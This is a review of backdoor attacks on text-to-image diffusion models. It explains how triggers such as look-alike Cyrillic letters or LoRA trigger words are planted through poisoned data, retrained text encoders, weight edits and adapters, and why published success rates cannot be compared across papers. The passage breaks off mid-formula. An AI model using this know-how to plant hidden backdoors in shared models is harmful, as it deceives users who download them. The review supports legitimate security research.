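# Comparing backdoor attacks on diffusion models: common frameworks, benchmarks and caption triggers

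## How a backdoored image generator works

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. One example is Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models that make images from written captions. A backdoored diffusion model makes normal images unless its input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, in which case it makes something the attacker chose in advance, called the target. Researchers have published such attacks since 2022, but mostly on different models and with different targets, so comparing success rates across papers meant little.

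Two papers tried to provide a common framework for the attacks. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) derived one attack that covers many diffusion models and many ways of generating images with them. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran nine attacks and four defences in a single benchmark. To follow either paper, a reader needs to know how a diffusion model works and which of its parts an attacker can change.

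### From noise to image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out the standard recipe in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training starts from real pictures and adds a little random noise at a time, over 1,000 steps. A fixed schedule sets the amount: the variance of the added noise rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Gaussian noise adds up neatly, so nobody has to run the steps one by one. The picture at step t is

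xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original picture, ε is random noise, and āₜ is a number that falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the schedule advances. On this schedule the original still has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, against 0.96 for the noise. By step 1,000 its weight is about 0.006, and for practical purposes only noise remains.

The denoiser is a network that learns to remove the noise. For each training example, the program picks a picture, a step number and a sample of noise, then mixes the picture and noise by the formula. The denoiser receives the mixture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the actual noise. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions, and the older Stable Diffusion models use the same design.

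To make a new picture, a procedure called the sampler runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise. At each step, it gets the denoiser's estimate and subtracts a scaled part of it, until a clean image is left. The original sampler also adds a little fresh noise after each subtraction. Other samplers add none, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes the noisy kind, and an ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes the noiseless kind. Some samplers can also skip steps. For example, visiting every second step doubles the speed (Truong, Dang and Le, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, 2024).

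The sampler is not part of the trained weights, so a user can pair a downloaded denoiser with any of several samplers. An attacker who has altered the denoiser may not know which one the user will pick.

A model with no input besides noise is unconditional. After training on faces it makes faces, and chance decides which.

### How a caption steers the image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder, a pair of networks for compressing and restoring images, shrinks each picture to a much smaller grid of numbers. Diffusion runs on that grid, which saves a great deal of computation, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the result back into pixels. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the caption into an embedding, a list of vectors with roughly one for each word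 or word fragment. Stable Diffusion took its text encoder ready-made from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions.

Cross-attention layers inside the denoiser connect the caption to the image. Each location in the half-finished image produces a query vector, and each caption vector produces a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key, turns each location's match scores into weights that sum to one, and gives that location the weighted sum of the values. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query or key vector. With the caption "a dog on a bench", the region where an animal is forming should draw mainly on the vector for "dog", and the region under it on the vector for "bench". This happens at every denoising step, so the caption affects the image throughout.

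The text encoder is much smaller than the U-Net. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives about 860 million parameters for the U-Net and 123 million for the encoder. Newer models use several text encoders. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) counts two in SDXL and FLUX, three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1. Stable Diffusion 3 also replaces the U-Net with a transformer. Most research on text-encoder backdoors has still used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has one encoder and a U-Net.

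### Trigger, target, specificity, utility

When a user types "a dog on a bench", a clean model and a backdoored one both draw a dog on a bench. If the user replaces the o in "dog" with the Cyrillic letter о, which looks the same but has a different character code, the backdoored model draws a cat on the bench. The Cyrillic letter is the trigger and the cat is the target. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) used look-alike letters as triggers, and the swap of dog for cat comes from the benchmark of Lin and colleagues. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists other triggers, including an invisible zero-width character, the sentence "I like this photo." and the phrase "beautiful dog".

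Specificity is how reliably the trigger produces the target, which in this example means how often the Cyrillic letter yields a cat. Lin and colleagues also include in specificity how much of the rest of the caption still appears in the image. If the bench disappears along with the dog, the backdoor has changed more of the image than the attacker intended. Utility is how well the model works when the trigger is absent. The ordinary "dog" should still give a good picture of a dog, and captions about boats or kitchens should work as they did before.

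An attacker needs the model to produce the target output when the trigger is present and to work normally otherwise. A model that draws cats for every dog caption reaches its target each time, but users would abandon it within a day. Normal output alone is not enough either, because an unmodified model has full utility but no backdoor.

An unconditional model takes no caption, so the attacker puts the trigger in the starting noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) illustrates this with a face generator, using a pair of eyeglasses as the trigger and a particular picture of a cat as the target. The attacker adds a second noising process to the training, which turns the cat picture into noise containing the eyeglasses rather than plain noise. The denoiser learns to reverse both processes, so the sampler produces a face from plain noise and the same cat picture every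 time from noise containing the eyeglasses.

### Publish, check, accept

The usual account of how a backdoored model reaches its victim predates modern diffusion models. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described it for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Because training is expensive, a user gets a network from someone else, measures its accuracy on examples held back for testing, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

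*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, by Chou and colleagues, applies this to image generators. The attacker publishes a model, for instance on Hugging Face, and states its training data and image quality. The user downloads the model, generates images from clean inputs and computes a quality score, usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures the distance between the statistics of the generated images and those of reference images, so lower is better. The user accepts the model if its score is close to or better than the advertised one. The attacker can freely change the training data, loss function and settings, and releases the model once satisfied with both its specificity and its utility.

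This check cannot expose the backdoor, because the user tests only inputs without the trigger, and the attacker trained the model to behave well on those. To find the backdoor, the user would have to guess the trigger or search for traces of it.

*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) also considers a variant in which the user downloads a clean model from a legitimate source, and the attacker poisons the data the user later fine-tunes it on. In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) imagine a start-up that builds a compromised model into a paid service and ends up serving customers offensive or copyright-infringing pictures. The motive can also be commercial, as in Truong and colleagues' example of a model that draws Starbucks whenever the caption contains the word "coffee".

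To activate the backdoor, someone has to get the trigger into the input. This is plausible for captions, because people copy prompts from strangers and use prompt-rewriting tools that could insert an odd character without anyone noticing. It is much less clear for noise triggers. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) object in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that an attacker has no access to the starting noise on a victim's machine, so "such attacks have little practical value". That seems right for plain generation, where the software draws the noise itself. The objection is weaker when the user gives the model a picture to repair, because the picture can carry the trigger. Chou and colleagues include this use in their scenario.

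### Where a backdoor can enter

A noise trigger enters through the starting noise, but the backdoor, which is the learned link from trigger to target, is stored elsewhere. Where it is stored determines what the attacker must control and what the victim must download.

The most familiar way to install a backdoor is to poison the training pairs. An attacker adds pictures of cats on benches to a training set, with captions that contain the doctored "dog", and whoever trains on the set unknowingly installs the backdoor. This can work for caption triggers because captions are part of the data. For noise triggers, the attacker also needs control over the training, because the training program draws the noise itself and the attacker must change how it does so.

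The attacker can also put the backdoor in the text encoder. They leave the denoiser alone and retrain the encoder until the doctored caption has nearly the same embedding as "a cat on a bench", so the denoiser draws a cat on a bench. Struppek and colleagues point out that the attacker needs no knowledge of the rest of the victim's pipeline. Many systems reuse the same pre-trained encoder unchanged, so the backdoor does not have to survive further training. If a model has three encoders, the attacker must also decide how many to alter.

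An attacker can also put the backdoor in the denoiser's weights by fine-tuning on an altered objective. This is the standard method for unconditional models, and Chou and colleagues showed in *VillanDiffusion* that caption triggers can work this way too, with the text encoder unchanged. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes a line of work that uses model editing, in which the attacker changes selected weights directly instead of training the model.

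Personalisation methods can also be used to plant a backdoor. They teach an existing model a new word for one subject, such as a user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. Some methods store only a new vector for the word, while others adjust the model's weights. If the photographs used to teach a word for a dog show a cat instead, the word becomes a trigger that makes the model draw the cat.

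The last route is the add-on adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction α·B·A, where A and B are two thin matrices and α sets the strength. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-8 correction needs only 12,288 entries, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. The files are often 2 to 200 megabytes, and users of sharing sites such as Civitai choose them by preview pictures and ratings, with no practical way to inspect them for safety. Harmless adapters already come with "trigger words" that call up their style or character, so an instruction to type a special word would hardly look suspicious.

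In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress that earlier attacks required the victim to download a compromised base model, whereas a backdoored adapter works on a clean one. *LoRango* (2026) uses two adapters that each appear benign alone. Loading both together triggers the backdoor, and the caption contains nothing unusual.

### Why a generator is harder to judge than a classifier

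The best-known backdoored classifier, built by Gu and colleagues, reads street signs and labels a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The error is simple because the network can only output a label from a fixed list, and the attacker has chosen one of those labels. To measure the attack, researchers show the network many signs with the sticker and count how often it outputs that label. Two groups that test on the same signs can compare their results.

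A generator outputs a picture, so the attacker has many possible targets to choose from. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take 2 to the power of 24,576 different values. Lin and colleagues distinguish five kinds of target: a fixed picture, a patch stamped onto an otherwise normal picture, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style.

A backdoor attack can also succeed partially. Given the doctored dog caption, a model might draw a cat on a bench, a cat with no bench, a dog with a cat beside it, or an animal that could pass for either. An evaluator who looks only for a cat would count the second image as a success, but one who checks the whole caption would count it as half a success. Struppek and colleagues, in one of the earliest papers on the subject, warned that a success rate does not easily describe such behaviour, which they called more qualitative.

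The same measure of success doesn't work for every kind of target. If the target is a fixed picture, an attack can reasonably be scored by how much the output's pixels differ from the picture's. But many different images match a target like "a cat on a bench". A tabby on a green bench and a black cat on a white one would both be complete successes for the attacker, even though their pixels may be almost entirely different.

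## Why published attack results could not be compared

The nine attacks in BackdoorDM, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, first appeared in separate papers between 2022 and 2024. Each research group chose its own model, training data, target and measure of success. Most reported that their attack worked well, which was usually true under the conditions they had chosen.

### The nine attacks

Four of the attacks put the trigger in the starting noise. BadDiffusion, from *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, uses a visible pattern as the trigger and one fixed picture as the target. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) uses a second noising process similar to BadDiffusion's, but also gives the attacker a special sampler for triggered noise. Its target can be a single picture or a whole class of pictures, such as horses. VillanDiffusion extends BadDiffusion to other models and samplers, and to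 caption triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) replaces the hand-made trigger with a learned one. Its attack, InviBackdoor, alternates between adjusting a faint pattern until it produces the target and training the denoiser to respond to that pattern. A cap limits how far the pattern can change any pixel.

The other five use captions. RickRolling, the text-encoder attack from *Rickrolling the Artist*, can replace the whole caption or add an attribute such as a style. BadT2I, from *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), retrains the U-Net instead. To replace dogs with cats, Zhai, Pu and colleagues gave the U-Net a noisy picture of a cat and a triggered caption about a dog. They trained it to match the prediction of a frozen clean copy given the same picture and a caption about a cat.

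Lin and colleagues describe the remaining three attacks. BiBadDiff changes only the training data, by giving some pictures the wrong caption. PaaS uses a personalisation method, either Textual Inversion, which stores only a new word vector, or DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights. EvilEdit writes the link between trigger and target directly into the cross-attention weights and needs no training pictures.

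| Attack | What it alters | What the attacker needs | Original model and data | Target | Original measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Denoiser | Control of training | DDPM; CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ | Fixed picture | Pixel error (MSE) |
| TrojDiff | Denoiser, and the sampler for triggered noise | Control of training and sampling | DDPM, DDIM; CIFAR-10, CelebA | Class of pictures, or fixed picture | Classifier for classes; MSE for a fixed picture |
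| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | Control of training | Several unconditional and text-to-image models; CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ | Fixed picture | MSE |
| InviBackdoor | Denoiser, with a learned trigger | Control of training | Unconditional models on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ; an image-editing model on MS-COCO | Fixed picture | MSE |
| BiBadDiff | Training data | Ability to add mislabelled pictures | Text-to-image model; small classification dataset | Patch | Success rate on simple captions |
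| RickRolling | Text encoder | The encoder and a set of captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4; LAION captions, MS-COCO for testing | Different caption, or added attribute | Similarity of embeddings; CLIP similarity |
| BadT2I | U-Net | Control of training | Stable Diffusion 1.4; LAION, MS-COCO for testing | Patch, replaced object or style | Classifier trained for each type of backdoor; MSE; CLIP similarity |
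| PaaS | Word vector or model weights | A few pictures | Text-to-image model | Replaced object | None listed by Lin and colleagues |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | Access to the weights | Text-to-image model; no pictures | Replaced object | Fixed-label classifier; CLIP similarity |

DDPM is the standard model of Ho and colleagues, and DDIM is a variant that generates images in fewer steps. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small images in ten classes, and the CelebA sets contain celebrity faces. LAION is a very large collection of captioned web images, and MS-COCO contains captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

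### What the attacker controls

BadDiffusion and TrojDiff look like close relatives, but their scores describe different situations. BadDiffusion starts from ordinary noise with the trigger added and runs the ordinary sampler. In TrojDiff the triggered starting noise is

x = (1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε

where δ is the trigger image, ε is random noise and γ sets the balance between them. Chen and colleagues used a picture of Hello Kitty as δ, with γ at 0.6. The random part is therefore only 60% as strong as a standard sampler expects, and the trigger's contribution has to be removed along the way. Their special sampler corrects for both at every step.

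The victim in their scenario receives only the trained weights and runs a standard sampler. TrojDiff's published scores measure what the attacker can produce with the special sampler, not what would happen if triggered noise reached the victim's own software. BadDiffusion's scores cover the victim's case, but only for the sampler used in the test. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues reported that BadDiffusion fails with ODE samplers, including DDIM and the popular DPM-Solver.

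The caption attacks differ just as much in what the attacker needs. RickRolling requires access to the text encoder and some captions, and Struppek and colleagues ran 100 training steps in about 100 seconds on one graphics processor. Zhai and colleagues assumed full control over training and used four processors for up to two hours, even for their quickest backdoor. The BiBadDiff attacker can only add bad examples to somebody else's dataset. An attack that succeeds half the time under that restriction could be more worrying than one that succeeds nine times in ten with full control of the model, but a table of success rates would rank it lower.

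### Models, baselines and training time

The original experiments ranged from CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels to Stable Diffusion. Even in the experiments on faces, TrojDiff used CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, while BadDiffusion used CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256.

Image quality scores differed between papers even when they used the same model and test set. Struppek et al. and Zhai et al. both attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured image quality with 10,000 captions from the MS-COCO 2014 validation set. Before any attack, the clean model had an FID of 17.05 in one paper and 12.97 in the other. Each group drew its captions at random, and the two probably also used different settings to generate the images or compute the score. The gap of about 4 points is far larger than the effect Zhai et al. found from their own attack, which raised FID by at most 0.47. Comparing the raw FID scores of the two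 backdoored models would therefore mostly have shown differences in how the two groups ran their evaluations.

Papers could report only the change from the clean model, but that change depends on which clean model they use. Chen and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 model with an FID of 3.18. When they fine-tuned it on clean data alone, its FID rose to 4.60. With the Hello Kitty trigger and horses as the target, the backdoored model scored 4.74. The backdoor therefore appears to raise FID by 1.56 points relative to the original model but by only 0.14 relative to the fine-tuned one. Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned model as their baseline, which is fairer because it separates the effect of the backdoor from that of extra training. Few of the other papers include such a control.

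Whether an attack appears to work can also depend on training time. In one TrojDiff experiment, the success rate was 0% after 20,000 training steps and 85.9% after 50,000. Zhai and colleagues found that their patch backdoor needed about 2,000 steps, while their backdoors that replaced objects or styles needed about 8,000. A comparison that gave every attack the same short training run would favour those that take effect quickly, even if a slower one ended up more reliable.

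The amounts of poisoned data are also hard to compare. In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues found that modifying 5% of the training examples was enough in most settings on CIFAR-10. TrojDiff, as Lin and colleagues point out, adds poisoned examples to the dataset without changing the existing ones, so the same percentage describes a different training set. BadT2I gives its data requirement for object replacement as a count, with 250 pictures of the original object and 250 of its replacement.

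### Some targets are easier than others

Chen and colleagues tested the same attack with different targets, and its success rate varied with the target. They measured success as the share of triggered images that a classifier assigned to the target class. With the Hello Kitty trigger on CIFAR-10, this share was 90.1% when the target was horses and 99.3% when it was a handwritten figure 8.

The classifier recognised 90.0% of real horses and 99.43% of real handwritten eights. Both attacks scored close to these rates, so the classifier's mistakes explain the lower score for the attack on horses. Without the figures for real pictures, a reader would have concluded that the attack itself was weaker.

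BadT2I's results vary in a similar way. Zhai and colleagues reported a success rate of 98.8% for a patch showing the letter M and 88.5% for a patch showing a line-drawn face. Replacing dogs with cats succeeded 65.8% of the time, and turning images into watercolours 60.1%. If one group had published only the letter M result and another only the watercolour result, their attacks would have seemed very different.

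Pixel error against a fixed target picture can be measured without a classifier, but it can depend heavily on which picture is chosen. Li and colleagues tested InviBackdoor on CIFAR-10 with two target pictures. At the loosest cap on the trigger, the error was 0.000192 for a hat and 0.00000277 for a cat, a difference of about 70 times with only the target picture changed. For the hat at a cap of 0.2, they reported an error of 0.00307 in their main results and 0.0000813 in a later experiment, presumably because some other setting differed. With variation this large within one paper, a tenfold difference between two papers is weak evidence that one attack is better.

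### Two success rates, two questions

Struppek and colleagues used several similarity scores instead of a success rate. One was a z-score for the version of RickRolling that replaces the whole caption. If that attack works, all triggered captions should have nearly the same embedding, whatever the user wrote. The z-score takes the average similarity between pairs of triggered captions, subtracts the average for the same captions without the trigger, and divides by the variance of the clean similarities. It would be high even if every caption had moved to the wrong target, so it helps that they also measured how close the captions came to the intended one. Neither score involves an image, so they also used CLIP to compare generated images with the target caption.

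BadT2I and EvilEdit both report an "attack success rate", but the two rates measure different things. In BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each type of backdoor to tell altered images from unaltered ones. Their rate is the share of triggered images classified as altered. According to Lin and colleagues, EvilEdit uses a ready-made vision transformer (ViT) that assigns each image a label from a fixed list. Its rate is the share of triggered images whose label counts as the target.

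Suppose an attacker gives a model 100 triggered captions about a dog on a bench. Fifty of the resulting images show a large cat, 20 show a small cat on a bench that fills most of the picture, and 30 show a dog. A classifier trained to spot this backdoor could reasonably flag all 70 images with a cat, for a success rate of 70%. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to choose one per image, and may well choose "park bench" for the 20 pictures dominated by the bench. The same images would then give a success rate of 50%. The evaluator also has to decide which labels count as a cat, because label lists often name particular breeds.

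Real results show a similar disagreement. Zhai and colleagues reported 65.8% for replacing dogs with cats. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 24.8% with ViT as the judge and 40.3% with GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that can answer questions about images. These scores differ by more than 15 percentage points for the same backdoored model. The change of judge may not explain the whole drop from 65.8%, because the original experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

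The two original success rates also don't measure whether the image matches the rest of the caption, so an attack that produced the same close-up of a cat for every caption could score 100% on either.

### Why the classifier benchmarks did not help

Researchers who study backdoored classifiers already had common test suites. Lin and colleagues name BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo, both from 2022, which collect attacks and defences for image classification. Both suites automate the usual test, which adds the trigger to labelled pictures and counts how often the classifier outputs the attacker's label.

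Very little of this procedure applies to a diffusion model. An unconditional model starts from noise, so there is no labelled picture to put the trigger on. A text-to-image model also needs a caption, and either model may run its denoiser hundreds of times before it produces an image to score. To reuse one of these suites, researchers would have had to add samplers, captions and a new scoring method, which were the parts that differed between the attack papers.

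Attacks on diffusion models also needed new designs. Chen and colleagues explain that an earlier attack on other image generators trained them on triggered inputs paired with outputs the attacker chose. A denoiser is never trained on such pairs, so the attacker has to build the trigger into the noising process.

Defences were also hard to transfer from classifiers to diffusion models. In their BadDiffusion experiments, Chou and colleagues tried Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a classifier defence that disturbs the network's weights on the theory that a backdoored classifier will then collapse towards the attacker's label. The original method scales each disturbance to the size of the weight, but on a diffusion model this made the training gradients explode. The method ran once they stopped scaling the disturbances to the weights. Even then, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 sharply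 increased the error in the recovered target picture. A poor result for this defence could therefore mean that the backdoor is hard to find, or only that the adaptation is fragile.

### Scoring since BackdoorDM

BackdoorDM removed many of these differences for the attacks it covers. For most of its text-to-image tests, Lin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, planted the backdoors with LAION data and tested them on MS-COCO captions. They also proposed using GPT-4o as a common judge, which answers yes-or-no questions about whether the target appears and whether the image still matches the rest of the caption. The same procedure works for patches, objects and styles without training a new classifier.

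Papers from late 2025 and 2026 have not settled on this procedure. Of those in the table below, *When LoRA Betrays* and *Tuning Just Enough* both ask a model about the images. The first uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general model, and the second uses BLIP, an older system that connects images and text. *Awakening the Hydra* combines CLIP with human raters. *BadBlocks*, an attack on selected parts of the U-Net, uses LPIPS and SSIM, which measure how similar two images look. *PEPPER*, a defence that rewrites captions, is closest to BackdoorDM because it uses both CLIP and GPT-4o.

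| Paper | How it scores success | Overlap with BackdoorDM |
|---|---|---|
| *PEPPER* | CLIP and GPT-4o | Both tools |
| *When LoRA Betrays* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A general model as judge, but a different one |
| *Tuning Just Enough* | BLIP question answering | Questions about the image, but a different model |
| *Awakening the Hydra* | CLIP and human raters | CLIP only |
| *BadBlocks* | LPIPS and SSIM | LPIPS, which BackdoorDM uses for utility, not success |

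Four of the five therefore do not use BackdoorDM's judge. *PEPPER* does use GPT-4o, but its scores would be comparable only if the questions, captions and attack settings also matched. GPT-4o could score the same image differently if one group asked "Is there a cat?" and another asked "Has a cat replaced the dog?"

Some of this variety is hard to avoid. Researchers who study backdoored LoRA adapters or models with several text encoders need their own experiments, because BackdoorDM's nine attacks do not include such adapters and its text-to-image experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, which have one text encoder each. These researchers could still ask GPT-4o BackdoorDM's questions, because the questions depend only on the caption, the trigger, the target and the finished image. Reporting that score next to their preferred one would give readers at least one number produced the same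 way across papers.

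## Sorting attacks by trigger, target and altered component

A shared judge can score any two attacks, but ranking them by score makes sense only if they attempt the same task. Turning a dog on a bench into a cat while leaving the bench unchanged is a different task from producing one stored picture on demand, and a high success rate on one is no evidence of success on the other. A fair comparison therefore starts by sorting the attacks. Lin and colleagues sort them by where the trigger goes and by what the triggered image should show. Anyone comparing attacks should also note which part of the model each one alters.

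### One objective for nine attacks

Lin and colleagues describe all the attacks in their benchmark with one training loss:

L = α · L(text) + β · L(noise) + γ · L(utility)

A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from doing what its trainer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. L(text) measures how far the model's response to a caption with the trigger is from the target. L(noise) does the same for starting noise that contains a trigger. L(utility) measures how far the model departs from normal behaviour when there is no trigger. α, β and γ set how much each of these losses counts, in that order. An attack that puts triggers only in captions has β = 0, one that puts them only in noise has α = 0, and one that uses both has α and β above zero.

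For an attack that trains the denoiser, the terms can take this form:

L(text) = average of ‖ε̃(x′ₜ, t, y ⊕ τ) − e′‖²

L(noise) = average of ‖ε̃(x′ₜ ⊕ δ, t, y) − e″‖²

L(utility) = average of ‖ε̃(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖²

ε̃ is the denoiser under attack. It receives a noisy picture, the step number t and, unless the model is unconditional, a caption y. The symbol ⊕ means "with the trigger inserted", τ is the caption trigger and δ is the noise trigger. The noisy picture xₜ is made from an ordinary training picture, and x′ₜ from one that shows the target. In the utility term, the denoiser should predict ε, the noise mixed into the picture, as in normal training. In the other two terms, it should predict e′ or e″, the values that lead the sampler to the target. With a noise trigger, the prediction must also account for the trigger pattern, which the sampler has to remove along with the noise.

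BadDiffusion, which makes a model generate a picture of a cat when the noise contains eyeglasses, has α = 0 because the model takes no captions. Its target function returns the same cat picture for every input. If the attacker modifies 5% of the training examples and averages the loss over the whole training set, the effective weights are β = 0.05 and γ = 0.95.

RickRolling fits the same formula, but its terms contain no pictures at all. Struppek and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the clean text encoder, E, and train a second copy, Ẽ, with these two terms:

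L(text) = average of d(E(y*), Ẽ(y ⊕ τ))

L(utility) = average of d(E(y), Ẽ(y))

The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, so it falls as the directions of two embeddings get closer. The caption y* describes what the attacker wants. When the attack replaces the whole caption, y* is the same for every user. When it adds an attribute, the attacker creates y* by replacing the word containing the trigger in the user's caption with the attribute. For example, if the Cyrillic letter is in "photo", "a photo of a dog" could become "a watercolour of a dog".

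Struppek and colleagues write the total loss as L(utility) + β · L(backdoor). Their β corresponds to α in the common formula, where RickRolling has β = 0 and γ = 1. Copying the value of β from one paper to the other would therefore put it on the wrong term.

The weights matter for comparisons because they trade specificity against utility. Lyu and colleagues built a backdoored LoRA adapter that draws a cat for "cool car", and varied the weight on the term that pulls the trigger's embedding towards "cat". The attack rarely worked at a weight of zero and worked almost every time at 1.0. Above 1.0, the word "car" alone also began to produce cats. Two groups running this attack with different weights could therefore report quite different results.

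### Supplied pictures and edited captions

An attacker can define the target by supplying images, either one fixed image or altered copies of the ordinary training images, such as copies with a logo stamped in the corner. The denoiser then learns to produce those images when the trigger is present.

The attacker can also define the target by editing the caption. Starting from "a dog on a bench", they can add text ("a dog and a cat on a bench"), delete text ("a bench") or replace text ("a cat on a bench"). A clean model can already draw the edited caption, so the attacker only has to make the backdoored model respond to the triggered caption as the clean model responds to the edited one. RickRolling does this with embeddings.

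An attacker who edits captions doesn't need to collect pictures, but can only target what the clean model can already generate. Struppek and colleagues say that their targets can be any concept that a user can describe in words and the generator can depict. That would usually exclude a particular photograph of a particular person or a logo designed after the model's training, so an attacker who wants one of those has to supply the image.

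Some attacks use both methods. BadT2I's swap of dogs for cats, for example, needs cat pictures and an edited caption. The LoRA attack of Lyu and colleagues trains on cat pictures labelled "cool car" and also pulls the trigger's embedding towards that of "cat". In both cases the triggered image should show a cat in place of something else. Classifying an attack by what the triggered image should look like is therefore safer than classifying it by how the attacker built the target.

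### The five target types

The table below defines the five target types in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. For models that take captions, the examples use the caption "a dog on a bench".

| Type | What the triggered image should show | Example | Attacks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageFix | One particular picture, whatever the rest of the input | The same cat picture every time | BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion, InviBackdoor |
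| ImagePatch | A normal image with a small picture stamped on it | A dog on a bench, with the letter M in a corner | BadT2I (patch version), BiBadDiff |
| ObjectAdd | Everything in the caption, plus an extra object | A dog and a cat on a bench | None with a score |
| ObjectRep | The caption with one object swapped for another | A cat on a bench | BadT2I (object version), PaaS, EvilEdit, RickRolling (whole-caption version) |
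| StyleAdd | Everything in the caption, in a different style | A watercolour of a dog on a bench | BadT2I (style version), RickRolling (attribute version) |

ImageFix and ImagePatch need supplied pictures. ObjectAdd and StyleAdd correspond to adding text to the caption, and ObjectRep to replacing it. No type corresponds to deleting text, although Struppek and colleagues suggest using their method to make a text encoder forget words associated with nudity or violence, which would make image generation safer.

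Lin and colleagues proposed ObjectAdd in their benchmark, although Struppek and colleagues had already mentioned in 2022 that their attribute attack could add objects. Lin and colleagues showed ObjectAdd with example images, but the scores released with their code include no attack of this type, so nobody can tell from the benchmark whether adding a cat is easier or harder than swapping one in. Adding could well be harder, because the model has to draw the dog and the cat together, and image generators sometimes leave out one of two animals even without a backdoor.

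The types also leave out some targets that existing attacks use. TrojDiff can target a whole class of images, such as horses. This is not ImageFix, because each triggered image can show a different horse, and it is not object replacement, because an unconditional model has no caption in which to replace an object. TrojDiff belongs in the first row of the table only when its target is a single image.

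### Where the classification strains

RickRolling's whole-caption version fits the table worst. It is meant to make the model follow the attacker's caption while, as Struppek and colleagues put it, "ignoring the original text description". If the attacker's caption is "a cat", then "a dog on a bench" should produce a cat and no bench. Under ObjectRep, the missing bench counts as damage. In the benchmark, only 5.5% of the other caption details survived this attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 85.3% for EvilEdit. The low figure is accurate, but it mostly reflects the attack's purpose. Adding a sixth type for attacks that replace the whole scene would solve this problem.

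EvilEdit has the right type, but the formula describes only the attack's aim, which is for triggered captions to act like edited ones and other captions to work as before. EvilEdit achieves this with a direct edit that makes the trigger's embedding produce roughly the same keys and values as the target's, without step-by-step training to lower a loss. The formula doesn't show this method or how long it takes, although speed is EvilEdit's main attraction.

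The attacker in BiBadDiff does not choose the loss and can influence the balance between its terms only through the number of mislabelled pictures. BiBadDiff still appears next to the patch version of BadT2I, whose attacker controls the whole training run. The formula has no term for the attacker's access, so the comparison has to record it separately.

The formula also does not specify which weights the attacker changes, which matters for adapters. The attack by Lyu and colleagues is easy to classify by trigger and target, because "cool car" is a caption trigger and generating a cat instead of a car is ObjectRep. But the backdoor is in an adapter that modifies both the text encoder and the U-Net, and someone who downloads an adapter expects it to change the model's output.

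To measure image quality, Lyu and colleagues used a harmless adapter as the clean reference for their own attack and the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 for BadT2I, PaaS and EvilEdit. They acknowledge that the references "necessarily differ". Each choice is sensible for its own attack, but the resulting FID scores should not be ranked together. Their attack scored 15.97 and EvilEdit 16.31, and this small gap could easily come from the different references.

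One comparison in the same paper does support a ranking. Lyu and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter on the poisoned data, without their extra loss term or their heavier weighting of the early denoising steps. This adapter reached the target 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 99.8% for the full method. Both adapters had the same trigger, targets, base model, test caption and judge, so the result is good evidence that the additions made the attack work, at least for this trigger.

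### A trigger with no fixed wording

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested a kind of trigger that is harder to classify. Their attack, SemBD, responds to the meaning of a caption. In one example, the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The caption "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" activates the backdoor, and "In the backyard, this cat ran after a butterfly" should too. The model then generates an image of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

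SemBD changes the matrices that turn caption embeddings into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. For each kind of matrix, the trigger term is

L(text) = sum over wordings of ‖W̃ · cᵢ − W · c*‖²

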